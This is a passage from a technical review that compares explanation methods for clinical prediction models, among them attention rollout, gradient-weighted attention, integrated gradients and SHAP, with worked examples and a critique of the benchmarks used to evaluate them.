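In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how misleading such weights can be. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the summary position's attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first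 layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. The model was right 96% of the time, so it had learned which words mattered, but its attention weights in the upper layers were almost uniform.

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original words. It assumes that each position's vector is a weighted average of the vectors below it. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so every position keeps part of its old content. Rollout allows for this by averaging each layer's matrix of attention weights A with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the results for all L layers:

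Â = ½A + ½I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

A two-layer model might have a summary position and two events, heart failure and low potassium. In the first layer, the heart failure position puts 0.8 of its weight on potassium and 0.2 on itself, and each of the other two positions attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary position puts 0.9 on heart failure and 0.1 on potassium. A heat map of the last layer would show 0.9 and 0.1. Rollout gives heart failure 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27, and potassium 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05, or 0.23. The two scores are close because the heart failure position put most of its first-layer attention on potassium.

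Rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71 in the verb task. On DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film reviews, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout also did badly on the medical coding models. It uses only a transformer's attention weights and the added input, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout's results as a description of how influence spreads through attention, not of what the hidden states contain.

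Another weakness of rollout is that its map doesn't depend on the outcome, so a doctor would get the same map for "will die" as for "will survive". The documentation of PyHealth, the open-source toolkit in which Fan and colleagues released their code, recommends rollout for finding which medical codes drove a prediction, but also states that the method ignores which outcome the user asks about.

### Gradient-weighted attention

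Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout can't distinguish evidence for an outcome from evidence against it, and that it often highlights irrelevant words. Their method combined gradients with relevance scores that it passed backwards through every part of the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves. Fan and colleagues cite the 2020 paper, but the PyHealth code implements the simpler formula from 2021:

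Ā = the average over all heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

Here ∇A contains the gradient of the chosen outcome's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and the software updates it once per layer, from first to last. The row of R for the summary position then gives each event's credit.

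The table shows an invented example with one layer and one head.

| Event | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Low potassium | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Cataract | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.050 | 0 |

A heat map would highlight diabetes, but the predicted risk barely changes with the weight on diabetes. Potassium gets nearly six times as much credit as diabetes. The cataract gets zero credit, and a doctor can't tell from the zero whether the cataract lowered the risk or had no effect.

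Chefer and colleagues had tested the 2020 version mainly on photographs. They masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the classifier's accuracy as more of the image disappeared. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Average accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with the last layer's raw weights. When they applied their method to the last layer alone, it was 18.0%, still better than rollout over all the layers. Most of the gain in that test therefore came from the gradients and relevance scores rather than from following the weights through the network.

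### Integrated gradients and SHAP on a patient record

The other methods in the comparison don't need attention weights. Integrated gradients compares the patient's record x with a neutral record x⁰, called the baseline:

credit for input i = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × the average gradient for input i on the straight line from x⁰ to x

Fan and colleagues approximated the average with 50 steps. The credits add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient's record and the baseline record. If those outputs are 0.60 and 0.10, the credits add up to 0.50.

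SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It adds the events in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the risk is 10% with neither of two events, 30% with heart failure alone, 15% with low potassium alone and 45% with both. Heart failure adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25 points. Low potassium adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. The seventeen events in the earlier table have 131,072 possible combinations, so Fan and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, which tries a sample of combinations and estimates the values by regression.

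Both methods depend on how they define an absent event. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several possible baselines, including all zeros and the population average. For a potassium test, no living patient has a value of zero, and the average describes a patient with normal potassium, not one who wasn't tested. SHAP can fill in absent inputs with reference values or with values that fit the rest of the record, but the two choices agree only if the inputs are independent, which heart failure and furosemide, for example, are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

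### Three tasks and three models

Fan and colleagues trained three models for each of their tasks, which were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. The models were StageNet, a recurrent network from 2020; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer.

| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Ketoacidosis, AUROC | Ketoacidosis, F1 | Length of stay, accuracy |
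|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 0.958 | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.168 | 58.6% |
| StageAttn | 0.944 | 0.696 | 0.845 | 0.057 | 58.2% |
| Transformer | 0.949 | 0.613 | 0.840 | 0.094 | 24.3% |

The researchers conclude that adding attention to a recurrent model doesn't harm its predictions. That is roughly right, though AUROC fell by about 1.5 points on both tasks for which they report it. The F1 score for ketoacidosis fell by two-thirds, but F1 depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction. AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, hardly changed (0.079 and 0.078). The transformer did badly on length of stay.

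They then explained about 1,000 randomly selected predictions per task with each method. Besides the three methods above, they tested LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network in one step. GIM adjusts the gradients because softmax can hide an input's influence: when one attention weight falls, the others rise to compensate. Gradient-weighted attention works only on the two models with attention, so it has six model-task pairs and the other methods have nine. A method won a pair if it had the higher value of

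comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients | Lost to gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 4 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

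Three of the six methods sometimes did worse than a random ranking, which is a serious failing in software meant to explain predictions to doctors. DeepLIFT did worse than random only on models with attention. LIME learned from only 200 altered copies of each record. More copies might have improved its results, but it would have taken longer to run.

Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, so it would take roughly 40 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients and would take less than three. Fan and colleagues therefore call SHAP and LIME infeasible, which is reasonable for whole populations, but a doctor looking at one patient could wait the eight seconds or so that SHAP takes. The better reason to avoid SHAP here is that integrated gradients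 beat it in seven of nine pairs and took less time.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study didn't test raw attention weights, so it is not evidence for or against the heat maps in the earlier studies. The closest evidence comes from the medical coding models of Edin and colleagues. If we apply the same combined score to their averages, plain attention gets 0.58, behind gradient times input with 0.62 and the product of attention, gradient and input with 0.67.

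Six pairs are also too few to rank the top two methods, since a fair coin tossed six times gives at least four heads about a third of the time. The pairs share datasets and models, so they provide even less information than six separate trials, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Fan and colleagues report one exception to their preferred method's lead and attribute it to the transformer's poor training on length of stay. That poor training can explain only one of the two pairs on which integrated gradients did better. The preferred method's large speed advantage doesn't depend on these close comparisons.

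The ketoacidosis results provide little information about patients who develop the condition. The transformer was right in 99.7% of cases but had an F1 score of only 0.094, which is possible only if at most about 0.35% of the cases were positive. A random sample of a thousand cases would contain about three or four positives at most. The rest would be patients without the condition, and there may be no event that explains the prediction for them, as with discharge summaries that don't mention diabetes.

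According to its documentation, PyHealth reverses the signs of the scores before ranking events when a model with two possible outcomes predicts the negative one. Gradient-weighted attention has already set its negative scores to zero by then, so the reversed ranking can't separate events that lowered the risk from events that had no effect. If Fan and colleagues used this setting, it may have worsened the winning method's results.

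The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. Suppose one method has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.5, and another has 0.4 and 0.2. The first scores higher on comprehensiveness, but the second scores higher on the product, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), by 0.32 to 0.30. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the general problem that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently.

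Both parts of the score also rely on removing inputs, which PyHealth does by setting them to zero by default. If integrated gradients also used zero as its baseline, the test would favor it, because both would compare the actual inputs with zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that training cover such changes. Fan and colleagues don't describe any training on masked records, so their test may not meet this condition. The paper also requires an explanation's scores to predict the size of each removal's effect, not just rank the inputs correctly.

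A doctor should also know whether a score refers to a whole visit or a single code. If a model combines the codes of each visit before it computes attention, PyHealth calculates one score per visit and copies it to every code in that visit. For the woman's hospital stay in November 2022, heart failure, diabetes and furosemide would all get the same score. Her doctor could see from the explanation that the stay mattered, but not which diagnosis or drug did.

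### CVTA: masking the highest and lowest weights

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested raw attention weights in October 2026. Their model, *CVTA*, forecasts a patient's next measurement from the latest value of each variable, the time since that measurement and the latest rate of change. It has a simple final formula:

forecast = last value + correction from recent values + correction from rates of change

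The two corrections come from attention over the variables. Each variable's vector contains information about that variable alone, so an encoder can't have moved evidence from one variable's vector to another before the model applies the weights. This removes one of the main objections to reading attention weights as explanations.

On PhysioNet, an intensive-care dataset with 37 variables, removing the three largest weights from each forecast and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). The original error was about 0.0023, so this made it nearly twenty times as large. Doing the same with the three smallest weights lowered the error by 0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht take this contrast as evidence that the weights are faithful. The table gives errors for some of the variables, in thousandths.

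| Variable being forecast | All weights | Without the top three | Without the bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 1.02 |
| Creatinine (a kidney test) | 2.02 | 9.06 | 2.02 |
| ALT (a liver test) | 2.48 | 3.55 | 2.48 |
| Troponin I (a sign of heart damage) | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

The test shows that the model needs its attention layer and that the variables with the largest weights supply much of the layer's contribution. The near-zero effect of removing the smallest weights is less informative, because a variable whose weight is already close to zero adds little to a weighted sum, whatever it contains.

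The size of the other effect is also hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), the top three variables had half the total weight. Removing them would double the other weights, and the rest of the network may never have been trained on such a combination. A fairer test would also remove randomly chosen variables and those that a gradient method ranks highest, as Serrano and Smith did in 2019.

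The weights also don't reflect the largest part of many forecasts. In another example, the patient's last creatinine value was 8.89 and the model forecast 9.34. Attention supplied only the difference of 0.45. The previous value enters the formula directly, so it would stay in the forecast even if creatinine's attention weight were zero.

A more basic problem is that the model doesn't use the measured values to calculate the weights. It uses only the identity of the variable it is forecasting, which variables have earlier measurements, and the time since each one. A patient with a lactate of 17 and a patient with a lactate of 1 would get identical weights if staff had measured the same variables at the same times. Joshi and Hauskrecht attribute the large weight on bicarbonate in the lactate example to the link between lactate and acid in the blood. That link may be why the model learned to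 use bicarbonate in general, but the weight can't show that the model responded to this patient's acidosis.

### Earlier and newer clinical benchmarks

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, handled the problem of unfamiliar inputs differently. They predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 features per stay. To test an explanation method, they removed the features it ranked highest from the whole dataset, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. The retrained model was therefore tested on the same kind of records it was trained on.

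ArchDetect, a method from research on how inputs interact, did best on every model. According to *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, the models included an LSTM and a transformer, and the other methods included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP. Fan and colleagues didn't test ArchDetect, so we can't tell from the two studies whether it would do better than gradient-weighted attention.

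Retraining also changes what the test measures. If the researchers remove the code for diabetes, the new model can learn to use metformin instead and predict just as well. Diabetes would then appear unimportant, although the original model may have relied on it completely. The test measures whether the removed features carry information that the remaining ones can't replace, but a doctor wants to know which features the model in use relied on.

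Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, measured how well two popular explanation methods agreed with the recorded trigger of each alarm about a deteriorating patient. They concluded in their subtitle that the methods were "Untrustworthy but could be useful". Poor agreement is a good reason not to present an explanation as the cause of the deterioration, but it doesn't prove that the explanation misdescribes the model. The model may have predicted the deterioration from an earlier sign than the one that set off the alarm.

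Other comparisons on health data leave out attention over a patient's history. *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* applied SHAP, LIME and a rule-based method to a large set of health records and found that the methods sometimes ranked different features highest. *Explainability in action*, from July 2026, compares five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on four tabular healthcare datasets.

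Another benchmark from July 2026, *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), scores explanations of heart-trace classifiers by how well they match the part of the trace that medical guidelines use for the diagnosis. The paper states that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Because it applies every method to the same model and recordings, it also concludes that methods that disagree can't all be tracking the model equally well. Someone would still have to test the methods on the model to find out which ones are wrong.
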